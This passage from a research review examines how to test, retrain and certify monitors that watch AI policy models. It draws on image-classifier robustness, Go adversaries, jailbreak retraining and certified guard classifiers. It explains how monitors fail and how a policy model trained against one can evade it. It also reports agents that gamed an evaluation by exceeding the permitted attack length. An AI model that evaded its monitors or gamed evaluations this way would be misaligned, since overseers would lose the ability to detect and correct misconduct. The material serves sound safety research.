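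The agents also needed supervision. When one could find no more real improvements, it began to game the evaluation, for example by exceeding the permitted attack length. Its reported score improved without any gain on unseen cases.

### Requirements for testing a monitor

A developer who reports that a monitor catches 95% of a collection of known misconduct has run a fixed test. Athalye and colleagues say that an adaptive attack should come only after the defense is completely specified, and they compare this final attack to evaluating a model on test data. For a monitor, this means freezing its design, instructions and threshold before looking for new misconduct that it misses. If the developers retrain the monitor on the misconduct this test finds, the retrained monitor needs a new test.

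The people or agents running the test should know how the monitor works, including its instructions and the examples that trained it. Otherwise they will probably use generic attacks. MELON's results suggest how much this knowledge can help an attacker. The policy model may never have the same information, but a test that assumes it does helps developers avoid overestimating the monitor. Developers should also state whether the test represents training, selection or deliberate evasion, because these allow such different numbers of attempts that a single "robustness" figure would mean little.

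The effort put into testing a monitor has to match how the monitor will be used. A few hundred handwritten transcripts are a weak test for a monitor that will score 8,192 responses in every training batch. The most direct test is to train a copy of the policy model against the monitor and measure misconduct by some other means. Whatever the method, testers should increase the effort until the results stop changing. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and added restarts in their attack on the per-label detectors, accuracy fell by only one more point, which gave them some confidence that they had searched far enough.

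A failed attack can mean that the monitor is good or that the attack is bad. Defensive distillation and Sabre both looked stronger than they were because bad attacks were mistaken for good defenses. One safeguard is to run the same attack on a monitor with known weaknesses. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the new monitor is no evidence of safety. Carlini and Wagner did this kind of check when they tried their modified attack on an ordinary network, where it succeeded 86% of the time. The number of attempts also matters. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the monitor would miss about 80 of 8,192 misbehaving responses. This bound applies only to the kind of attempts that the tester made.

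Testers should combine their attacks case by case. Suppose two attacks each get a different half of the misconduct past a monitor. Reported separately, each attack leaves the monitor catching 50%, but an adversary who can choose between them for each case gets everything through.

Scoring the test is harder for text than for images, because somebody has to decide whether an unflagged transcript still contains misconduct. Language models often make this decision, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found in a human audit that leading models did no better than chance on average under the unusual conditions of robustness tests. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand for this reason. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) also reports that correcting bugs in existing test software raised measured attack success by up to 28%. Hidden tests and records that the policy model cannot edit would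 avoid part of the scoring problem for monitors.

Evaluations should also report a monitor's false-alarm rate, measured on realistic harmless behavior at the same threshold as its detection rate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agent security still use fixed attacks and that published results mostly omit false alarms. The survey notes that a defense that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behavior is impractical.

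### Planting weak points

Even a strong attack usually yields an average, which can hide a few very weak spots. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) plants such spots deliberately to help find them. The auditors choose a small share of the training pictures that probably lie near the boundary between two labels, and give each the most plausible wrong label. These mislabelled pictures are the "canaries". After training, the auditors keep the canaries whose wrong label the classifier has learned and search for a small change to each that brings back the correct label.

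One test used a standard form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training pictures turned into canaries. The ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of normal pictures, and the search succeeded on 91.1% of the canaries that the classifier had learned. The figures for a second training method were 38.7% and 64.3%. The two methods look almost equally robust under the ordinary attack but differ widely in the audit. Jung and Szyller also audited two defenses with mathematical certificates. The certified regions were much smaller around canaries than around normal pictures, but no attack succeeded inside any certified region.

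The 91.1% does not estimate how often a classifier fails in normal use. The classifier learned each canary's wrong label despite similar pictures with correct labels, so it is not surprising that a small change to the picture restores the correct answer. The audit is more useful for comparing training methods than for judging a single system. A developer could try something similar by training a spare copy of a monitor with a few mislabelled transcripts, but would have to define "a small change" for behavior and would not want to deploy the copy.

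### Choosing a problem that does not require robustness

Carlini offered the 2024 talk to AI alignment researchers as a cautionary tale. After more than 9,000 papers, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had barely improved in four years. Carlini advised them to avoid any safety problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem, meaning one they could solve only by also solving adversarial examples.

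Carlini thought text might be easier to defend than images because an attacker has far fewer possibilities. An image classifier may take a million continuous inputs, whereas a text has perhaps a thousand words from a vocabulary of about a hundred thousand tokens. But defenses for text are much harder to evaluate. Carlini could determine within two days whether a defense for images worked, and believed that nobody could do this for a language model. The attacker's goal for images is a simple formula that gradient descent can optimize efficiently, but there is no such formula for whether a text gives dangerous instructions. A defense for text could therefore be sound without anyone being able to confirm it. *Claudini* and similar work have improved the attacks since then, but defining success still seems to be a problem, given how unreliable the judges are.

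Whether Carlini's warning applies to monitoring depends on how developers use the monitor. If they include its score in the reward and also rely on it to catch whatever the policy model learns to do, they need a classifier that withstands sustained optimization, which nobody has yet built even for small photographs. A held-out monitor that checks a finished model can be much less robust because nothing has searched for its particular errors, although evasions learned against another monitor may transfer to it. A program that compares a payment with the company's own records may avoid the problem. Following Carlini's advice would mean relying on held-out monitors and programs of this kind as much as possible. The comparison with photographs may be too pessimistic, since attackers in image research have full access to the classifier and control every pixel, and Carlini suggested that defending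 against such attackers may have been too hard a problem.

Monitors that would fail an adaptive test can still be worth using. Nasr and colleagues consider guard models useful, within limits, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. For a policy model, the equivalent of an unsophisticated attack is misconduct that no training or selection has shaped to avoid the monitor, such as an agent's careless false report that it has finished a task. Such misconduct may well be common, and a monitor that catches most of it is worth running. Developers can use ordinary test data to show how much of it a monitor catches, provided that they don't present the same figure as evidence about a policy model trained against the monitor.

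## Retraining a monitor on the cases it missed

When a test uncovers misconduct that a monitor missed, developers can retrain the monitor on those examples. Adversarial training automates this by generating attacks against a classifier as it trains. It is the most widely studied defense for image classifiers and, unlike most of the defenses in the previous section, it gives real, though partial, protection. The best classifier still mislabels about a quarter of altered CIFAR-10 pictures, and when researchers hardened a superhuman Go program in a similar way, new adversaries kept beating it.

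### One round of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, J is the classifier's error, θ its parameters and ε the perturbation budget. The inner problem is to find the change δ that makes the error as large as possible, and the outer problem is to find parameters that keep this worst-case error small on average over all pictures.

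For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, one round goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and shift each pixel by a random amount within the budget.
2. Attack the network with seven steps of projected gradient descent, moving every pixel by 2 at each step and keeping the total change within 8.
3. Give the altered pictures their original labels and take one ordinary training step on them.

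When the same picture comes up again, the search starts from a new random point and attacks the current classifier, so the attacks change as the classifier does.

Step 3 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although they depend on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but the worst-case error still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also ran the inner search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The final errors were tightly clustered, with no outliers, so the team conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much larger errors.

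The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier labeled 45.8% of pictures correctly under a 20-step attack. It labeled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design without adversarial training. Small networks trained this way sometimes assigned every picture the same label.

### Training on a fixed set of attacks

A weak inner search produces a classifier that resists only weak attacks. When Mądry and colleagues replaced the search's seven steps with a single large one, the network overfitted to the narrow set of pictures this produced. It could not resist the multi-step attack and did poorly on unaltered pictures.

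A collection of past attacks is narrower still, because it does not change when the classifier does. In the twelve-defense study, the language-model defenses trained on known attacks failed almost completely for this reason. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly. They trained one language model, without showing it any known attacks, to reword harmful requests so that a second model would answer them. They then retrained the second model to refuse the rewordings that had worked. Against five attack methods absent from training, the second model's score for giving harmful help fell by 43.2% on average. An otherwise identical model trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalize to the other methods.

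Even the better approach lowered the score by only 20% to 28% under an attack that adapts to the model's refusals. On one benchmark, translated requests worked better after retraining, though the score stayed low (0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.040). The retrained model refused none of 100 harmless requests, but its score on a general test of answer quality fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. These results concern a model's refusals, and a separate monitor might respond differently.

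### Progress on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, the leaderboard described earlier, records the progress of adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. Each row after the first gives the most robust entry published up to that year.

| Year | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0% | 94.78% |
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
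| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

Gains slowed from 22 points in the first two years to 8 in the next four. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed the 2024 classifier first. *VanillaBench* gives a higher record of 75.28% for the same classifier with an extra processing step, but RobustBench reports that a stronger attack lowers this to 73.10%.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs has also recovered, although robust classifiers are still less accurate than undefended networks of the same design. The average gap in *VanillaBench* is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet (at half the perturbation budget) and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels rather than CIFAR-10's ten.

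A made-up example shows one way that making a classifier robust can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a classifier reads one strong clue and 100 weak ones. The strong clue is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Each weak clue leans toward the correct label by 0.25, with random noise of size 1. Added together, the weak clues give the right answer 99.4% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every clue by 0.5 can make all the weak clues lean toward the wrong label, and a classifier that relies on them is then right only 0.6% of the time. The same attacker can't change the sign of the strong clue. A robust classifier should therefore use only the strong clue and accept 90% accuracy.

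The same trade-off may apply to monitors. Tone and phrasing might help a text monitor recognize misconduct, but a policy model can easily change them. A monitor that learns to ignore these clues will probably miss more cases of ordinary misconduct or raise more false alarms.

### Data, compute and pictures that fool people

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the slow progress, one of which is a shortage of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that in a simple model of data, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training method or type of classifier. The paper also found a similar gap in experiments on images. Later progress fits this explanation. The 2024 record-holder on CIFAR-10 trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the dataset's 50,000 training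 images.

Compute is another limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who built that classifier, trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the error to a formula:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. The fit implies accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. The researchers' best classifier took a little over 10²¹ operations.

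The remaining 10% seems to come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team and GPT-4 the 2,629 altered test pictures that their classifier got wrong. They judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning that the attack had erased the original object or, in 39% of these cases, produced a convincing picture of something else. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three raters from one team is a small sample, but their results imply human accuracy of about 90%, close to the limit the formula predicts.

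A perturbation budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change the right answer, so part of the leaderboard's gap to 100% is not a failure of the classifiers. Most of the gap is, though, and more computing power alone is unlikely to close it.

### Hardening a Go program

Image attacks follow a gradient, within a fixed limit on how much the image can change. The Go experiments are closer to a model evading its monitor because the attacker is a trained policy. It can make any legal move, and it learns by trial and error which positions its target plays badly.

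Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained the KataGo adversary mentioned in the first section. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the parameters. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass and repeated the attack. The second adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched program by getting it to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones.

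Adversaries that lose to amateurs at Go can beat far stronger Go programs by exploiting one specific weakness. This suggests that a policy model could evade its monitor without being more capable than the monitor.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. KataGo's developers had already started the first, which adds positions from known attacks to the program's practice games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo. In each round KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the vulnerability came from the old type.

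The table shows how adversaries trained against each version performed. "Search" is the number of positions the program under attack examines before each move. For KataGo, 64 positions are enough for superhuman play.

| Program under attack | Search | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no hardening | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
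| After 5 months of added positions | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| After 1 year | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| After 1 year, different trick | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| After 1.4 years | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| After 1.4 years | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds, same new adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
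| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Every defense worked against the attacks it had trained on. KataGo trained with added positions never lost to the original adversary, and the nine-round version lost only a few percent of its games to earlier adversaries in the series. But most of the new adversaries won with variants of the same ring-shaped trap. People find these variants just as easy to counter, since they only need to capture the stones inside the ring in time. KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes without learning the general idea.

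Retraining still made KataGo harder to attack. After the nine rounds, the adversary trained from a separate starting point did well when KataGo's search was limited, but won only 4% of games when KataGo searched more. The retraining also weakened its ordinary play, as the original KataGo beat the nine-round version in 66% of games.

### Whether repeated rounds converge

Nine rounds may be too few. Some alignment researchers expect repeated correction to work well enough for the learned reward models that stand in for human judges, and the argument applies equally to monitors. They argue that a monitor only has to be right about what the current policy model does, not about every possible input, and that fresh labels can keep it accurate as that model changes. On this view, poor robustness only means that developers need more labels, and larger models have tended to need fewer labels for a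 given task.

Others doubt that people can supply enough labels. If the monitor generalizes from each correction, a modest number may be enough. If each correction fixes only near-copies of one case, the number needed could grow exponentially, and developers might as well have people score the policy model's behavior directly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* adds that a policy model might exploit its helper model faster than people can supply corrections.

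Suppose developers have k candidate rules for recognizing misconduct, one of which is always right, and the monitor follows the majority of the remaining rules. Each time the monitor makes a mistake, at least half of those rules were wrong, and the developers discard them once someone supplies the correct answer. The monitor can therefore make at most log₂ k mistakes, whatever the attacker does.

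Suppose transcripts differ in 20 yes-or-no features. If the right rule is to flag anything that has at least one feature from some unknown subset, there are 2²⁰ candidate rules and the monitor makes at most 20 mistakes. If the monitor must learn a separate verdict for each combination of features, an attacker can force a mistake on every one, or about a million mistakes in total.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied learning from successful attacks in general. They bounded the number of such attacks using the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some rule in the class is always right. Their results need no limit on how far an attacker may change an input, which suits monitoring because behavior has no good measure of distance. However, someone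 must show the learner every successful attack with its true label. The bounds also allow an exponential gap in the number of attacks, so they don't settle the debate, and the dimension is probably too large to be reassuring for large neural networks.

Researchers could test whether repeated retraining converges. After each round, they would train a new adversary that played no part in earlier rounds and record how much effort it needed to evade the monitor. If that effort rises steeply from round to round, the retraining is converging. They would also need to check that corrections for one kind of evasion reduce misses on other kinds, and that false alarms stay low.

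The Go results are mixed by this standard. Against the nine-round KataGo with its search set to 256, a new adversary won over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days of computing, less than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the unhardened program. When KataGo searched more, the attack took considerably more computing.

Results from shorter experiments with language models look better. In *RvB* (2026), researchers retrained guardrails (filters that screen prompts) over four rounds. The share of attacks stopped rose from 0% to 45%, later versions still caught earlier attacks, and false alarms stayed low. This is the closest published parallel to retraining a monitor, although more than half of attacks still succeeded after the last round. *ARES* (2026) reports a larger improvement after repairing both a language model and the reward model that scored it. A second round of attacks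 found failures 4.3% of the time, down from 63.5% before the repair. Removing the remaining failures would typically make the model refuse too many legitimate requests.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger models benefit more from defensive training, so scale might eventually favor the defender. For now, the Go results seem the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, because Tseng and colleagues tested their final program against adversaries it had never faced.

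### Finding and labelling what a monitor missed

When an attack on a Go program succeeds, the program loses the game, so its developers learn of the failure immediately and need nobody to label it. Developers of a monitor get no such signal when it misses misconduct. If one unflagged transcript in 1,000 contains misconduct, reviewers who choose transcripts at random must read about 1,000 to find each missed case for retraining. Hidden tests and independent records can reveal some misses with much less work.

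A held-out monitor could find other missed cases. But if developers use its flags to retrain the monitor used in the reward, the held-out monitor indirectly influences the policy model's training and is no longer held out. The developers would then need another check for the finished model.

Labels can also be wrong. If the search for missed misconduct turns up honest behavior, as can happen in testing, a monitor retrained on those cases would learn to flag honest behavior. Markasserithodi and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by multiplying two scores, one for getting past the model's refusals and one for keeping the original harmful purpose, so an attempt that lost that purpose scored close to zero.

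Even with perfect labels, retraining protects mainly against the kinds of evasion the inner search can produce. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that testing image classifiers under several measures of distance reveals failures that testing under one measure misses. The FAR.AI essay cites evidence that making a classifier resist one type of attack can weaken it against another.

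For an activation probe, developers can run the inner search with little compute by shifting the activations along the probe's gradient. But a training run can change the policy model in ways that small shifts to its current activations don't imitate. For a text monitor, the search needs something that can write plausible misconduct. As in testing, the most realistic choice is a copy of the policy model trained against the monitor, but this also takes the most compute. In the nine-round Go experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for attacks that take less compute, such as ones that alter a network's internal activations instead of its inputs, so that developers can use a wider variety.

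After correcting the monitor, developers can continue training the policy model that learned the evasion, or return to a checkpoint from before the evasion appeared. If they continue, the retrained monitor may remove the evasion or may push the model toward a new variant of it. If they return to the earlier checkpoint, they would train again with the corrected monitor and repeat the process until the misconduct stops. This would use far more compute, but the final model would not have been rewarded for the evasions they found. The number of restarts would also directly measure how many corrections the monitor needs.

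## What a mathematical guarantee for a monitor would cover

An adversarially trained classifier may still fail against a stronger attack. A certificate proves that no attack within a stated region can change the classifier's output. Researchers can now certify image classifiers with billions of parameters, but only against small changes to the image.

A certificate for a monitor would guarantee that its verdict stays the same when the input changes within a set limit, but not that the verdict is correct. Nobody has a suitable limit for changes in a policy model's behavior. Limiting how far training moves the policy model avoids this problem, but the guarantee is then useful only if training moves the model very little.

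### Randomized smoothing

One widely used method turns any classifier into a slightly different one that comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard version. To label a picture x, it does the following:

1. It makes many copies of x and adds random Gaussian noise of size σ to every pixel.
2. It runs the original classifier on each noisy copy.
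3. It outputs the most common label.

The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every picture within a Euclidean distance R of x, where

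R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof works because a slightly shifted picture has a cloud of noisy copies that overlaps heavily with the original cloud. Suppose there are two labels, 90% of the original copies get label A, and an attacker moves the picture by a distance d. The proof uses only the 90% figure, so it has to allow for the classifier that would lose the most A labels. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and it still gives label A to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ) of the shifted picture's copies. This share is 61% at d = 0.5 and falls to 50%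 at d = 0.64, where the majority could change. The proof doesn't depend on the network's size or design, and nobody could prove a larger radius from the same information.

This certificate's radius of 0.64 is too small to cover the change to the panda picture. If each of the picture's roughly 150,000 inputs changes by 0.007, the Euclidean distance is 0.007 × √150,000, or about 2.7.

Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and a cautious lower estimate of pA, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. If that estimate was one half or less, the method returned no answer. Large radii need many samples. Even if every copy gets the same label, at σ = 0.5, 100 copies can certify a radius of only 0.75, while 100,000 can certify 1.9. More noise allows larger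 radii but makes the pictures harder to recognize.

### Bound propagation and Lipschitz limits

Other methods analyze the network itself. Bound propagation starts with the range of values each input could take and works out the range for each activation, layer by layer. For example, if one value lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and another between 0.4 and 0.6, then twice the first minus the second lies between 1.2 and 1.8. If the top label's score stays the highest throughout the final ranges, the method certifies the picture.

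The ranges are often too wide because the calculation ignores how values depend on one another. If a value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, subtracting it from itself always gives zero, but the rule for ranges allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting bounds are too loose to be informative for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

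If a network has a Lipschitz limit of K, moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most K·d. For a two-label classifier whose label depends on the sign of its output f(x), no input change smaller than |f(x)|/K can alter the label. The usual way to find K is to multiply the limits of all the layers, which can give a uselessly large number. With 32 layers that each have a limit of 1.5, the product is about 430,000, even if the network's true limit is far smaller.

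*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using only operations that never increase distances, so K is 1. Its networks have up to 2 billion parameters and need neither sampling nor an allowance for chance. However, the paper points out that attention, a central part of transformers, has no straightforward Lipschitz limit. The method therefore doesn't carry over easily to text monitors.

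An activation probe is much easier to certify because its score is a weighted sum. Suppose the averaging probe described earlier, with weights w, reads n tokens and its score exceeds the flagging threshold by m. Then no change to the activations with a total Euclidean length below m√n/‖w‖ can remove the flag. This certificate is exact and takes almost no compute. But it helps only if something keeps the change below that length, and a training run has no such limit.

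### Progress and cost on ImageNet

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that get the correct label and a certificate of at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 on full-size ImageNet pictures, on which no other certified method had worked. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares newer methods, including its own and UCAN, at σ = 0.5.

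| Method | Unaltered pictures | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Computing per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 67% and 57% (one classifier per radius) | 49% | 37% | 110 seconds |
| Standard smoothing, rerun by Lin and colleagues | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 seconds |
| UCAN | 65.3% | 58.9% | 50.1% | 121.6 seconds |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 seconds |
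| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | Not reported | 22.4% | One run of the network |

Laplace-bridged smoothing is faster because it replaces the noisy copies with a calculation that treats most of the network as linear near the picture and then approximates the distribution of the answers. Its radii are only as reliable as these approximations, so they are weaker evidence than the other figures in the table. LipNeXt does better at a radius of 0.14, with 41.2% certified accuracy and 57.0% ordinary accuracy.

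Smoothing also depends on training the original network with noise. When Lin and colleagues applied standard smoothing to a network trained without noise, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 0.2%. A developer therefore could not expect useful certificates from simply adding smoothing to an existing monitor.

The computation required would be a serious problem for monitors. With 2,000 noisy copies per response, certifying one training batch of 8,192 responses would take about 16 million runs of the monitor. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, standard smoothing certified 70% of pictures with 2,000 runs each, while the paper's test approved 56% with 51 runs each. The weaker guarantee is that, on average, no more than 5% of inputs will get approval after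 an attacker has flipped the answer. The rate could be much higher for a particular kind of input.

The less compute-intensive test also requires a sample of unaltered inputs that resemble the ones it will later be used on. Transcripts from a policy model in training don't meet this condition, because they change from batch to batch and have no unaltered versions.

### A stable verdict can be wrong

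Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate's radius is only a minimum distance to the nearest input with a different label, although it is often described as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the current label is wrong, the certificate guarantees that nearby inputs get the same wrong label. Their example is a classifier that assigns every input the same label, which would be certified for every input. A monitor that scored every transcript as harmless would also be certified for every transcript, even though it would miss all the harmful ones.

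This also happens with working classifiers. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, produced altered pictures that received both a wrong label and a certificate. One was a black swan that a smoothed classifier labelled "hook". On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the altered pictures had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural pictures. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the averages were 0.38 for altered pictures and 0.61 for natural ones. A large radius is therefore not a reliable sign that a picture is unaltered.

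These certificates were all correct. The alterations were hard to see but larger than the certified radius, and the pictures close to each altered one did get the same wrong label. Misconduct that a monitor confidently scores as harmless could likewise get a large radius, while honest but unusual behavior near the threshold could get a small one.

Stability can cause errors. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found small changes to pictures that certified classifiers provably ignore, even though human labelers judged that they alter what the picture shows. The classifier gives both pictures the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them. A monitor would make the same kind of error if its certificate covered the one-word edit that makes the false return-label report honest.

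Certified accuracy partly addresses these objections because it counts only correct labels. But measuring it requires a test set with known answers, and its guarantee for new inputs covers only small changes to pictures that the classifier already labels correctly. Developers run a monitor because they don't know which new transcripts contain misconduct.

Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to search. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), an attack that used this information found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. For a monitor, this suggests keeping both the score and the certified radius out of the reward.

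Cullen and colleagues warn that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They accept that partial protection has some value, but expect users to mistake it for full protection. Their criticism is weaker when the attacker can make only small changes to a correctly labelled input, because the certificate then rules out every such attack.

### Checking the last layer of a guard classifier

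Kezins and colleagues found a way to verify one part of guard classifiers, the text filters described earlier, without measuring distances between texts. They trained guards from three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic examples through each guard and recorded the activations that enter its last layer.

Next they drew a box around these activations, with a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value uᵢ in each direction. In many dimensions such a box is called a hyper-rectangle. The last layer computes a weighted sum and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1, so the lowest sum in the box is always at one corner:

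z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If the score at the lowest-scoring corner of the box exceeds the threshold, the guard flags every point in the box. Suppose two activations have weights 2 and −1, with b = 0. The first ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4. At the center of the box, the sum is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2, which gives a score of 0.88. At the lowest-scoring corner, the sum is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which gives a score of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard would flag the center but miss this corner.

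Kezins and colleagues found such a hole in every arrangement of boxes they tested, for all three guards, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones. However, the holes are points in activation space that the researchers could not convert into text, and nobody has shown that any real text produces them. The worst corner has extreme values in hundreds or thousands of directions at once, which may never happen with real text.

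Kezins and colleagues reply that some of their toxic examples also scored below the threshold. The Llama guard's lowest score was 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. These are real failures, but they weaken the case for the box method. A box around all the examples must fail if even one scores too low, and ordinary testing would have found that example. The Llama guard had caught all 100 toxic examples in a smaller test, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%.

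The researchers also tried a less strict method. They fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the toxic activations and calculated how much of the mixture the guard would flag. The result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lower thresholds raised it to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT, but the researchers' accuracy figures imply that at those thresholds the GPT-2 guard flagged 83 of 100 harmless test examples and the BERT guard flagged 59.

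Coverage describes the fitted distribution, which may differ from real text. The Llama guard flagged every toxic example in the small test, although its coverage was only 80%. Neither the coverage figure nor the test result verifies the layers that turn text into activations. The experiments also dealt only with toxicity.

The corner check would work directly on an activation probe, since a simple probe is a single layer of the same kind. Developers could repeat the check at every checkpoint with little compute. Choosing the box is harder. A single box for the Llama guard contained only 23% of the toxic examples that Kezins and colleagues had set aside. A box around known misconduct might likewise exclude most new misconduct, and training could move even known misconduct outside it.

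### Why a distance does not describe behavior

Researchers can also certify that a model withstands changes to a text, up to a set number of tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama 3 with a form of smoothing that removes random parts of the input instead of adding noise. In the paper's experiments, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

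A simple guarantee of this kind covers only a few changed tokens. Suppose a monitor checks many copies of a 200-token report, each showing only 20 randomly chosen tokens, and flags the report if it flags most of the copies. If the policy model replaces five tokens, about 59% of the copies contain none of the replacements, so the monitor's decision can change on at most 41% of them. The report is therefore certain to stay flagged if the monitor originally flagged more than 91% of the copies. If the policy model replaces seven tokens, 53% of the copies contain at least one replacement, and the guarantee fails even if the monitor originally flagged every copy. Rewriting the report changes far more than seven tokens, so the guarantee would not cover it.

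A larger limit would not solve the problem, because the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the behavior changed. Two reports that share hardly any words can make the same false claim. Distances between pictures have a milder form of this flaw. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change.

Gilmer and colleagues describe five kinds of restriction an attacker might face and look for a realistic case of each. The last column of the table below extends their list to policy models.

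| What the attacker must do | Realistic case | Closest case for a policy model |
|---|---|---|
| Make a change that nobody can see | None found | None apparent |
| Keep the content of a given input | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector | Rewording a given false report |
| Produce something that looks normal to people | Audio that secretly commands a voice assistant | Misconduct in transcripts that people also read |
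| Deliver some content or function | Spam and malware | Misconduct that still has to achieve its end |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone | Training that rewards a low monitor score and nothing else |

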